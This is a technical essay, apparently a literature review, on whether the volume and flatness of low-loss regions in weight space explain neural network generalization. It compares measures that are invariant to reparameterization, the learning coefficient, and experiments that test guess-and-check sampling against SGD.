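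The Fisher metric does have the practical advantage that recomputing it in new coordinates transforms it correctly. Standard software applies the chain rule to gradients but leaves $G = I$ unchanged, even though $G$ should change with the coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that a family of matrices, including the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, also transforms correctly when recomputed. Common shortcuts lose this property. For example, keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix gives the right answer only if the reparameterization changes each weight separately.

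The result does not determine which metric to start from. In the one-weight example, the minimum in region A is at $w = 1$ with curvature 4, and the minimum in region B is at $w = 10$ with curvature 1.

| Metric | Coordinate | H at A and B | G at A and B | G⁻¹H at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in w | w | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 |
| Uniform in w | ln w | 4 and 100 | 1 and 100 | 4 and 1 |
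| Uniform in ln w | w | 4 and 1 | 1 and 0.01 | 4 and 100 |
| Uniform in ln w | ln w | 4 and 100 | 1 and 1 | 4 and 100 |

Each metric gives the same answer in both coordinate systems, but whether A or B is flatter depends on the metric. Kristiadi and colleagues accept this and want people to choose a metric for its other merits, such as the statistical efficiency of the Fisher metric.

The demand for invariance can mean two things. One is that we must convert the density when we change coordinates, a requirement every candidate volume can meet, including Lebesgue volume in the original weights. The other is that no coordinates may have a special role, which rules out Lebesgue volume but not Jeffreys volume. The first requirement is only about consistency, while the second needs a reason why the original weights shouldn't be special, which is what the two sides disagree about. *Fisher-Geometric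 Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) still uses a Fisher-based measure to answer Dinh and colleagues.

Kristiadi and colleagues also leave symmetry aside, so keeping track of $G = I$ does not remove the factor of $10^{4101}$ that came from rescaling two layers.

### The optimizer's own geometry

Reparameterizing a trained network doesn't change its function, but reparameterizing it before training can change which function it learns. Suppose a model has two positive weights, and its training loss is $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2 - 12)^2$. Starting from $(1, 10)$, gradient descent with very small steps raises both weights equally and stops at $(1.5, 10.5)$. If gradient descent updates $\ln w_1$ and $\ln w_2$ instead, each weight moves at a speed proportional to its square, and training stops at about $(1.01, 10.99)$. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but they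 give different predictions on a new input whose output depends only on $w_1$.

In the limit of small steps, gradient descent follows

$$\dot\theta = -G^{-1}\nabla L .$$

Kristiadi and colleagues note that running ordinary gradient descent in new coordinates is equivalent to replacing $G = I$ with $G = J^\top J$ in the old ones. Here, that metric makes volume uniform in $\ln w$. This is a reason to treat some coordinates as special. If volume is supposed to predict where SGD ends up, the natural metric is the one SGD uses, which is $G = I$ in the weights the program trains.

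*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) takes an intermediate position. It removes the weight directions that don't change the function before measuring curvature, but accepts that in practice people use ordinary gradient descent on the weights.

The best evidence that the optimizer's metric matters comes from the stability of training. Along a direction with curvature $h$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$. If $h$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots by more than the last, so gradient descent can't stay in regions with curvature above this limit. Adam multiplies its steps by $P^{-1}$, where $P$ is a diagonal matrix with large entries for weights whose recent gradients were large. If $P$ were fixed, the limit would apply to the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1}H$, which is $G^{-1}H$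 with $G = P$. Adam also uses momentum, which raises the limit to $38/\eta$ at the usual setting.

Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested this on image classifiers, computing each gradient from the whole training set. With Adam, the largest eigenvalue of $P^{-1}H$ rose to about $38/\eta$ and stayed there, across a range of learning rates and other settings. With seven other adaptive methods, it also settled at or just above each method's threshold. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ usually kept rising, because Adam can enter sharper regions and adjust $P$ to compensate. When they froze $P$ partway through training and restarted with it, this eigenvalue mostly stopped rising. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) builds on the same threshold and suggests that it may explain why Adam tolerates such a wide range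 of settings.

Sharpness in the optimizer's own metric therefore predicts something about training that raw sharpness doesn't. But that doesn't show that volume predicts anything about training. The stability limit applies to the largest eigenvalue, whereas volume depends on all of them, and halving one eigenvalue out of a million changes the log volume by only 0.35 nats. The limit also can't separate good networks from bad ones. If every Adam run with the same settings ends at $38/\eta$, the resulting networks all have the same sharpness in that metric.

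Adam's metric is also a problematic basis for volume because $P$ depends on the gradients of recent steps. Two runs could pass through the same point with different metrics, and most points in a basin have no metric at all because training never visited them. SGD doesn't have this problem, because its metric is the same everywhere.

Kristiadi and colleagues compared the sharpness of minima found by SGD and Adam. They measured each minimum by the trace of $G^{-1}H$, where $G$ is the metric of the optimizer that found it. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a larger one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adam's minima were much sharper than SGD's. SGD also had higher test accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.1 percentage points on MNIST and 4.9 on CIFAR-100.

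They correctly describe this result as independent of the parameterization, but it depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies the Hessian by ten. It also multiplies $P$ by ten, because the gradients grow by the same factor. SGD's sharpness therefore rises tenfold, while Adam's, measured with $P$, stays the same. Summing the loss over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images instead of averaging it would make SGD's minima look 50,000 times sharper. A comparison between optimizers needs a single metric for both. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of that kind, in which an adaptive optimizer reached 40 times the raw sharpness of SGD on the same architecture.

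### Flatness relative to the size of the weights

Another approach is to choose a metric that removes the effect of rescaling. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, define the sharpness of layer $l$ as

$$\kappa^l = \lVert w_l\rVert^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H_l),$$

where $w_l$ contains the layer's weights, $H_l$ is the Hessian with respect to those weights alone, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. A small $\kappa^l$ means a flat minimum. If we multiply the layer by $\alpha$ and another layer by $1/\alpha$, the squared norm rises by $\alpha^2$ and the Hessian falls by $\alpha^2$, so $\kappa^l$ doesn't change. For the two-weight loss $(ab - 1)^2$, $\kappa$ for the first weight is $a^2 \times 2b^2$, which is 2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(3, 1/3)$.

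The measure changes if we rescale the weights of individual hidden units by different factors. Petzka and colleagues give a second measure that is invariant to this rescaling. It uses $w_j^\top H_j w_j$ for each unit $j$ in the layer, where $w_j$ contains that unit's incoming weights.

Neither measure survives a general reparameterization, despite the paper's title. In the one-weight example, $\kappa$ is 4 for A and 100 for B. If we apply the same formula to $u = \ln w$, A has $u = 0$ and so $\kappa = 0$, while B has $\kappa \approx 530$. The metric uniform in $\ln w$ also gave 4 and 100, because multiplying curvature by the squared size of the weight is the same as measuring curvature with respect to relative changes in the weight. So $\kappa$ is based on a metric in which a 1% change to a layer counts equally whatever the layer's size.

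Petzka and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 nine times for each of 16 combinations of initialization and batch size. A version of $\kappa$ that uses the trace instead of the largest eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.91 with the gap between test and training loss. They then rescaled the layers by random factors between 5 and 25. This correlation stayed the same, while ordinary Hessian measures became very weak predictors of the gap.

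The follow-up, *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020), gives a reason to measure relative changes. A layer multiplies its weights $w$ by the features $\phi(x)$ that it receives from the layer below, and for any matrix $A$,

$$(w + wA)\,\phi(x) = w\,\big(\phi(x) + A\phi(x)\big).$$

Changing the weights proportionally has the same effect as changing the features proportionally. If such a change barely raises the loss, the network still predicts the training labels when the features change slightly. This helps on new data only if examples with similar features have the same label. In a synthetic experiment, the correlation between flatness and generalization disappeared when that condition failed.

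The same paper compared five measures on 110 trained networks. Relative flatness correlated most strongly with generalization. The Fisher-Rao norm, which is also invariant to rescaling, had the weakest correlation, so invariance alone doesn't make a measure useful. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) studies relative flatness for convolutional networks, whose shared weights make the direct calculation too computationally demanding.

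### The learning coefficient

One property of volume is the same under all smooth coordinates and all smooth positive densities. It is the learning coefficient, the exponent $\lambda$ that describes how the region within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum loss shrinks as $\varepsilon$ falls:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

In some cases the formula also contains a power of $-\ln\varepsilon$, which doesn't affect the argument. The coefficient $\lambda$ comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, interpret it as the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when a small $\varepsilon$ is halved, since halving $\varepsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a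 disc with area proportional to $\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. For $w_1^2 w_2^4$, which is flatter near zero, $\lambda = 1/4$.

To see why $\lambda$ survives, suppose another measure has a density that stays between two positive constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$, near the minimum. Its volume $\tilde V$ then satisfies

$$c_1 V(\varepsilon) \le \tilde V(\varepsilon) \le c_2 V(\varepsilon).$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $\ln\varepsilon$, which is negative, gives

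$$\frac{\ln V(\varepsilon) + \ln c_2}{\ln\varepsilon} \le \frac{\ln\tilde V(\varepsilon)}{\ln\varepsilon} \le \frac{\ln V(\varepsilon) + \ln c_1}{\ln\varepsilon}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, $\ln\varepsilon$ goes to $-\infty$ while $\ln c_1$ and $\ln c_2$ stay fixed. Both outer expressions approach $\lambda$, so the middle one must too.

A smooth reparameterization has such a density, $|\det J|$, and so does a Gaussian prior. Plain volume and prior-weighted volume therefore have the same $\lambda$ in any smooth coordinates. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network doesn't change $\lambda$ either, because it is a smooth, invertible map that preserves the loss. The proof doesn't cover Jeffreys volume in a ReLU network, where the density is zero. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends the result to maps that merge many weight settings into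 one, such as the map from $(a, b)$ to $ab$.

The density does have to stay within positive bounds. Lau and colleagues give the example of a model with one parameter,

$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1,$$

where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The simple function has $\lambda = 1/2$ and the lookup table has $\lambda = 1/16$, so the lookup table has far more volume at small cutoffs. Lau and colleagues use this to show that a low $\lambda$ means a function is easy for a particular model to implement, which needn't make it simple in any other sense. The example also shows what can change $\lambda$. If we use $v = w^8$ as the parameter, the model contains the same functions, but both now have $\lambda = 1/2$. The proof doesn't apply because the density of $w$ in terms of $v$ becomes infinite at $v = 0$.

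One theoretical reason to care about $\lambda$ is its connection to generalization. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) cites results by the statistician Sumio Watanabe that the leading term of the generalization error is $\lambda/N$ for Bayesian learning from $N$ examples. Lau and colleagues say it is unknown whether the connection holds outside the Bayesian setting. In their experiments with an image classifier on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of $\lambda$ and higher test accuracy.

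These estimates aren't themselves invariant. The estimator adds noise to the weights and measures how much the loss rises, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}$ times the squared distance from the trained network to keep the weights nearby. For a bowl-shaped loss, a direction whose curvature is much larger than $\gamma$ adds about $\tfrac12$ to the estimate, and one whose curvature equals $\gamma$ adds 0.25. If that second direction corresponds to a single weight, storing the weight in units half as large divides its curvature by four but doesn't change $\gamma$, so the direction then adds only 0.1.

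### What the exponent is worth at a real cutoff

Regions A and B both have $\lambda = 1/2$, and so do $c = 0.1$ and $c = 2$ in the two-weight network, so the exponent can't rank either pair. The measures differ only in the constant $c$ of the volume formula, and the proof allows that constant to change. Lau and colleagues state that the volume itself isn't invariant at any cutoff.

The exponent decides which region is larger only if the cutoff is small enough. Suppose two networks have learning coefficients that differ by 1,000. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this contributes

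$$1{,}000 \times \ln 100 \approx 4{,}605 \text{ nats}$$

to the difference between their log volumes. With a million weights, a reparameterization that stretches each weight 1% more around one network contributes about 9,950 nats, which is the factor of $10^{4321}$ found earlier. The stretch is worth more than twice as much as the exponent, so it can reverse the order of the two volumes. The exponent overtakes it only below a cutoff of about 0.00005. If the learning coefficients differed by 100 instead, the cutoff would have to be below $10^{-43}$, which is far too small to measure.

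Scherlis and Belrose study $V$ itself partly because they want to compare networks that generalize well with networks that generalize badly, at cutoffs where the outputs differ noticeably. They can't make this comparison with an invariant exponent, and the volume they use instead depends on the measure.

### The slope for KL neighbourhoods

Scherlis and Belrose also measured how volume changes with the cutoff, which they set on KL divergence instead of loss. For Pythia 31M, the slope of log volume against log cutoff was consistent with $n/2$, the value expected if every direction has some curvature. The ConvNeXt classifier gave a similar result for cutoffs from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ nats. At $10^{-6}$ the measurement failed because of rounding errors.

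This is surprising, because researchers who estimate $\lambda$ from the loss get values below $n/2$. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that KL divergence may have fewer flat directions than the training loss, or that the Gaussian prior may limit how much the flat directions can contribute. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with the proof above, since a positive prior can't change the exponent in the limit. Under a Gaussian prior, a completely free weight contributes a factor of 1 at every cutoff, which lowers the slope.

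For Pythia, the true slope must be lower than $n/2$, which is 15.5 million. Some tokens are missing from the test text, which leaves about 10 million parameters free, so the slope can be at most about 10.5 million.

The estimator itself could produce the higher slope. Each random direction it samples almost surely changes some weights that matter, so the KL divergence grows as the square of the distance. The distance to the cutoff is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, and raising that distance to the power $n$ gives $\varepsilon^{n/2}$, however many flat directions the network has.

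The two-weight network shows the same effect. The whole region around a function has an area proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the KL cutoff, while the part that straight lines can reach has an area proportional to $\varepsilon^{3/4}$. An estimate from any fixed set of random directions is proportional to $\varepsilon$, which is the $n/2$ result for two weights. Scherlis and Belrose propose a slower method that computes volume from noisy gradient steps, similar to those used to estimate $\lambda$. Because this method doesn't use random straight lines, it could show whether the slope of $n/2$ is an artifact of sampling along them.

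## Does training favour regions in proportion to their volume?

Anyone who explains generalization by volume has to show that training is more likely to end in larger regions. Suppose networks that generalize well fill 99.9% of the volume of weights that fit the training data. Guess and check would then find such a network 99.9% of the time, but SGD works differently and could reliably end in the other 0.1%.

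The claim that training favours regions in proportion to their volume has content only if we choose the measure without looking at the training runs. If we trained a million networks and recorded where they ended, the results would form a probability distribution over weights, which is itself a measure. Under that measure, training lands in every region in proportion to its volume by definition. In practice, researchers choose the initialization distribution or a uniform distribution over a box.

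### Sampling from the posterior

Scherlis and Belrose separate a strong version of the claim from weaker ones. The strong version is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. With prior density $\rho$ and a loss $L$ that equals minus the log-likelihood, training would produce the weights $\theta$ with a probability density proportional to

$$\rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)} .$$

If training favoured regions in proportion to their volume, the optimizer would add no bias of its own, and one set of low-loss networks would be more likely than another only if it had more prior-weighted volume. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. It is true in principle for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that adds random noise to each gradient step, but only after an unrealistically long run.

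They give a simple case in which gradient descent breaks the strong version. Take a bowl-shaped loss with two weights,

$$L = \tfrac12\left(\theta_1^2 + 4\theta_2^2\right),$$

and draw both starting weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. With very small steps, gradient descent shrinks $\theta_1$ in proportion to $e^{-t}$ and $\theta_2$ in proportion to $e^{-4t}$. By time $t = 2$, the standard deviations across many runs are 0.135 and 0.00034, so the results are about 400 times as spread out along $\theta_1$ as along $\theta_2$. The posterior is only 1.6 times as spread out along $\theta_1$, and the ratio would stay below 2 however heavily we weighted the loss.

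Noise corrects this only if it has the right strength in each direction. If it is equally strong in every direction, the weights settle into a distribution whose log density decreases linearly as the loss increases, as in Langevin dynamics. But SGD's noise tends to be stronger in directions where the loss is steeper. If its variance were exactly proportional to the curvature, the results would spread equally along both weights, which is the opposite error.

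### Sampling whole basins

The failure in the bowl may not matter for generalization, since all the runs end near the same minimum and produce nearly the same network. Scherlis and Belrose therefore propose a basin volume hypothesis, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the region's total prior measure. The hypothesis allows the runs that end in a region to be distributed unevenly within it.

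They also give an exact formula that shows how far training departs from this. Let $\mu_0$ be the initialization distribution, $P_t$ the distribution of the weights after training for time $t$, and $A$ and $B$ two regions with low training loss. Then

$$\ln\frac{P_t(A)}{P_t(B)} = \ln\frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} + \ln\frac{P_t(A)/\mu_0(A)}{P_t(B)/\mu_0(B)} .$$

The first term on the right is the volume ratio. The second, the density ratio, compares how much training has raised the probability of each region. It is zero at the start of training and would still be zero at the end if the basin hypothesis were exactly right. The paper's weakest version of the hypothesis requires only that the volume term be larger than the density term, for suitable choices of $A$ and $B$.

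The one-weight example shows how even this can fail. The loss is low in region A, from 0.5 to 1.5, and in region B, from 9 to 11. Suppose initialization draws $w$ uniformly between 0 and 12, and the loss has a ridge at $w = 8$, so gradient descent reaches A from any start below 8 and B from any start above it. Training then ends in A two thirds of the time, although B has twice the volume. The ratio of A's volume to B's is $1/2$, and the corresponding density ratio is 4. If the ridge were at $w = 4$, training would end in B two thirds of the time, in proportion to volume.

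The size of a region's basin of attraction, the set of starting points that lead to it, determines how often training ends there. The volume hypothesis therefore holds only if large low-loss regions have large basins of attraction. Scherlis and Belrose's measurements don't test this. They found a larger basin around an ordinary network than around a poisoned one, but the two networks were trained on different objectives, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a single objective leads to each kind.

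### How often SGD finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the proportionality directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, for whole functions instead of basins. Their measure was function probability, $P(f)$, under a Gaussian prior. They compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. One is the Bayesian probability, which is the share of $f$ among random networks that fit:

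$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(S)$ is the total probability of all the functions that fit. The other, $P_{\mathrm{SGD}}(f \mid S)$, is the chance that a training run from a random start ends at $f$. They describe the second as a measure of the size of $f$'s basin of attraction.

To estimate it, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same two-class task. They usually stopped each run at the first epoch with no training errors, recorded the labels the network gave to a test set, and counted how often each list of labels came up. They estimated the Bayesian probability using the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks.

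The two probabilities were strongly correlated for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs (networks that read sequences), on images, film reviews and radar data. Replacing SGD with Adam or three other adaptive optimizers made little difference. Batch size affected how often Adam found each function, but changing the learning rate could compensate. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues concluded that trained networks generalize mainly because random networks are biased towards simple functions, and that the optimizer has a second-order effect.

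This is the best evidence that training favours regions in proportion to their volume, but it covers only the common functions. A million runs can't measure a frequency much below one in a million, while the Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The trained networks did concentrate on the small set of functions at the top of that range, as the hypothesis predicts. Within that set, a close correlation on a logarithmic scale can still hide differences that matter in practice. If the best function had a Bayesian probability of 5% and SGD found it 50% of the time, the two would be only one order of magnitude apart, but SGD would find it ten times as often as guess and check.

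Peleg and Hein also object that the infinite-width approximation doesn't apply to practical networks. Guess and check avoids the approximation by sampling real networks, but it is limited to very small training sets. Labelling images by coin toss would get all 32 examples in a two-class training set right about once in 4.3 billion tries.

### Guess and check against gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, so their measure was plain volume in a box. They trained LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, to separate two classes of images from between 2 and 32 examples. This network can label every training image correctly while mislabelling all 10,000 test images, but guess and check rarely found weights that generalised so badly, and its test accuracy was close to SGD's.

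That comparison held only between networks with similar losses. Chiang and colleagues divided out the size of each layer's weights so that it wouldn't affect the loss, then sorted the networks into bins by loss. In their slides for *Loss landscape is all you need*, they note that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks found by guess and check have higher losses. They also found similar accuracy with two other gradient-free methods on larger training sets. Both methods search step by step from an earlier solution, so Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

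Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and attributed the tie to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized SGD. Initial weights as large as 1 produce large outputs, so the loss is close to zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly. The gradients then almost vanish, and SGD effectively stops while the boundary between the classes is still close to those images. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, guess and check averaged 82.8% test accuracy. SGD averaged 83.6% from this initialization and 96.3% from a standard one.

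In another test, Peleg and Hein used guess and check to find networks that already fit the data, then trained them further with SGD. Test accuracy rose in almost all cases, and the final networks were no different from those SGD found from ordinary initialisations. From this they infer that the networks SGD tends to find fill only a small part of the volume that fits the data, because guess and check would have found them too if they filled most of it.

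Changing how the loss was normalized also reversed a finding about width. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of its layers' norms and found that guess and check improved with width within a given loss bin. Peleg and Hein argue that this makes networks of different widths hard to compare, because the product of norms overestimates how sensitive the output is to the input, and does so more as the rank of the weight matrices grows. When they divided instead by the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input, over all training and test images, guess and check got worse with width within a fixed loss bin.

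Without any bins, the average accuracy of guess and check and the share of random networks that fit the training data stayed about the same as the networks got wider, but SGD clearly improved. Since the fitting volume hardly changed, Peleg and Hein credit the improvement to SGD, which found boundaries further from the training images in wider networks. With more layers, guess and check got worse, SGD got worse or stayed the same, and fewer random networks fit the data. In this case, the change in volume does seem to explain the change in training.

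### Width and depth in a solvable case

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) proves results about guess and check for matrix factorization. The task is to recover a matrix from partial measurements by writing it as a product of other matrices, which act as the layers of a network. The paper uses prior-weighted volume, restricted to the weights that fit the measurements.

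They proved that guess and check falls to chance level as the layers get wider, for a broad class of priors. A two-by-two matrix shows how this can happen. Suppose the true matrix has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 6)$, and we see every entry except the 6. If the hidden layer has one unit, the second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing entry must be $3 \times 2 = 6$. With many hidden units, each entry is a sum of many random products. For suitably scaled Gaussian weights, the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables as the width grows. In that limit, the three visible entries carry no information about the fourth, so guess and check fills it in at random.

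Guess and check may still generalize in other wide networks. In the Gaussian process for a wide image classifier, similar images have correlated outputs, so the label of one image gives information about the label of another. The entries of the two-by-two matrix have no such similarity, so once width removes the link between them, guess and check has nothing to generalize from.

Depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check becomes perfect as layers are added, if the true matrix has rank one (all its rows are multiples of a single row) and the prior is a normalized Gaussian. This is probably because a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. If each layer shrank the second-largest stretch by 20% relative to the largest, 50 layers would reduce it to about 0.001% of the largest, leaving a matrix very close to rank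 one. So with more layers, the prior favours matrices that share the true matrix's structure. The two theorems use different priors, so they don't settle what happens when a network is both very wide and very deep.

### Large volumes in a bounded box

Other researchers estimated volumes with methods from physics, which can handle regions far too rare for guess and check to find. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, treated the weights like a system of particles and computed its entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test performance. They confined each weight to the range

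$$-\frac{2}{\sqrt W} \le w \le \frac{2}{\sqrt W},$$

where $W$ is the width of the network, and made weights that reached the edge bounce back. So their measure is plain volume in a box, which for a width of 100 runs from −0.2 to 0.2. They report that changing the range didn't change the results qualitatively.

On four tasks, the states with the most volume at low training loss matched or beat networks trained with SGD. On MNIST, their test accuracy was 76%, against 68% for SGD. Both did poorly for MNIST, where Fan and colleagues' network reached 97.7% after training on the full dataset. The advantage faded as networks got wider, and the published version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), describes it as more pronounced in narrower ones.

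Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had found the same pattern in a smaller experiment with the same box. The task was to separate two arms of a spiral from 40 training points, with networks of 116 to 258 parameters. Networks trained with Adam scored 71% to 78% on new points, while the volume-weighted average at the same training loss was 83% to 87%.

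These results support only half of the volume hypothesis. Networks that generalize well did fill most of the low-loss volume, but training didn't sample that volume uniformly, because it ended at worse networks than a uniform sample would contain. Ge Zhang therefore describes trained networks as out of equilibrium. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, from the same line of work, compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it sets as glass. Grokking is the sudden improvement of a network on new data long after it has fitted its training data. On this account, gradient-based optimizers first trap the network in a region that doesn't generalize, even though the regions that generalize have more volume.

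The box may also have made the large-volume states look better. With two classes, the loss on an example is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the network's outputs in favour of the correct label. The lowest total loss in Ge Zhang's comparison, 0.006 over 40 points, requires $z$ to be about 8.8 on a typical point. A network with a difference of only 0.1 can reach 8.8 without changing any predicted label if its output layer is made 88 times as large. The box often prevents this, because no weight may exceed 0.71 when $W = 8$. Low loss in the box therefore tends to select networks that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of their weights. Ge Zhang describes no such limit on the weights during Adam training. If there was none, the trained networks could have reached the same loss partly by growing their weights, and equal loss wouldn't mean an equally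 good fit.

### Counting networks with weights of ±1

Pakman and colleagues restricted every weight to $+1$ or $-1$, so they could count weight settings without choosing a box. They noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples while Yang and colleagues had used many more, and suspected that this explained the opposite results. To test this, they estimated how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples from all ten classes.

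The number of fitting networks falls off quickly on either side of the most common test accuracy, so a random fitting network would almost certainly score close to that peak. Pakman and colleagues compared the peak with networks trained on small batches (SGD) and on the whole training set at once (GD). Both used Adam and a method called BinaryConnect, which makes gradient training possible with binary weights. For their base model on MNIST, the test accuracies were:

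| Training examples | Typical fitting network | SGD | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

SGD's lead shrinks from 27.4 percentage points to 6.7. The lead of gradient training fell between 30 and 300 examples in all 12 combinations of two datasets, three architectures and two training methods. Between 300 and 600 examples, it fell in eight combinations and grew in the other four, which were the deeper model on MNIST with either method, and the base and deeper models on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) with SGD. Three of these increases were about one point, well within the variation between runs. The fourth, from 8.3 to 12.6 points for the deeper model on MNIST with GD, is harder to dismiss, but it is also no larger than the variation.

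The trend also depends on how we measure gradient training's lead. On MNIST, the typical fitting network in the base model made 1.7 times as many errors as the GD network with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio was also higher at 600 examples than at 30 for the other two architectures on MNIST with GD, but it fell on Fashion-MNIST. Although the gap in points narrowed, gradient training was still at least 5 points ahead in every comparison at 600 examples.

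A smaller gap in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that training follows volume more closely. Pakman and colleagues found that the number of networks at each accuracy peaks more sharply with more data, so each point of accuracy above the peak reduces the volume by a larger factor. If the logarithm of the count falls off like a parabola, and the peak's curvature rose about 17-fold between 30 and 600 examples, SGD's smaller lead at 600 would be just as improbable under random sampling as its lead at 30. Their curves cover only a 10-point window around each peak, so they don't directly give the volume at the accuracy SGD reached with 30 examples.

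Let $A$ be the fitting networks that score about 56% on the test set after seeing 30 examples, and $B$ those that score about 28%. $B$ contains far more networks, but training ends near $A$. If training starts from random signs, the density term in the two-term formula must therefore be larger in magnitude than the volume term and have the opposite sign. Even the weakest version of the hypothesis fails for these two regions.

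Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They also argue that simplicity bias makes the volumes of good solutions large. Even if it does, whether training selects solutions in proportion to their volume remains an open question.

### Measure, data, width or optimizer?

All of these tests used a uniform or Gaussian measure on the network's weights, or counted each setting of binary weights equally. They differed more in what they counted as fitting the data and in which networks they compared.

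| Study | Measure | Criterion for fitting | Trained networks compared with typical fitting networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* | Gaussian, by function, infinite width | Correct labels | Similar frequencies |
| Chiang and colleagues | Uniform in a box | Correct labels, similar normalized loss | About equal |
| Peleg and Hein | Uniform or Gaussian | Correct labels | Better |
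| Ge Zhang | Uniform in a box scaled by width | Equal loss | Worse |
| Yang and colleagues | Uniform in a box scaled by width | Low loss | Equal or worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Equal count of ±1 settings | Correct labels | Better, usually by less with more data |

The disagreement between Chiang and colleagues and Peleg and Hein comes from the optimizer. The two groups started SGD differently, and they also differed in whether they compared only networks with similar losses. Both drew weights from the same box, and neither the size of the box nor a switch to a Gaussian changed the guess-and-check results much.

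Data size probably explains part of the difference between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues, but it cannot explain all of it. Ge Zhang used only 40 examples, close to Peleg and Hein's maximum of 32, and the typical large-volume network still beat the trained ones. However, 40 points cover a two-dimensional spiral much better than 32 images cover the space of handwritten digits, so the number of examples may be a poor guide to how much the data constrain the network. The criterion for fitting also differs. Guess and check accepts any network with the right labels, including those that barely separate the classes, while requiring a low loss inside a box excludes most of those. The measure does matter here, because the size of the box determines how wide a margin a given loss requires.

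Width helps explain the direction of the results. Peleg and Hein found that SGD improved relative to guess and check as networks got wider, and Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of large-volume states faded. Pakman and colleagues' results mostly fit this pattern for SGD, whose lead was larger in the wider model than in the base model in five of six comparisons. Ge Zhang's experiment, where trained networks did worst, also fits this pattern, since each layer had six or eight units. The effect of width on the typical fitting network itself varied between studies. With more width, this network got worse on the spiral, stayed about the same for Peleg and Hein, improved slightly for Pakman and colleagues, and fell to chance in matrix factorization. The tasks differ so much that the choice of measure need not be the cause.

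The measure is harder to rule out as a cause of the conflicting results on depth. Extra layers made guess and check worse on images, better on the spiral, and perfect in matrix factorization under one prior. The targets may explain the difference, since the matrix factorization target is rank-one and a deep random product tends to produce a rank-one matrix. But the priors also differed, with the depth theorem holding for a normalized Gaussian and Peleg and Hein drawing from a uniform distribution, and nobody has run both priors on both tasks.

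Scherlis and Belrose suggest a test that would separate these factors better than comparing average accuracies. They propose estimating the prior measure of the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour. Comparing this measure with the prior measure of the final region would give the density term of their formula for individual networks. Repeating the comparison on the same training runs with a different measure for the final region would show which volume predicts training best.
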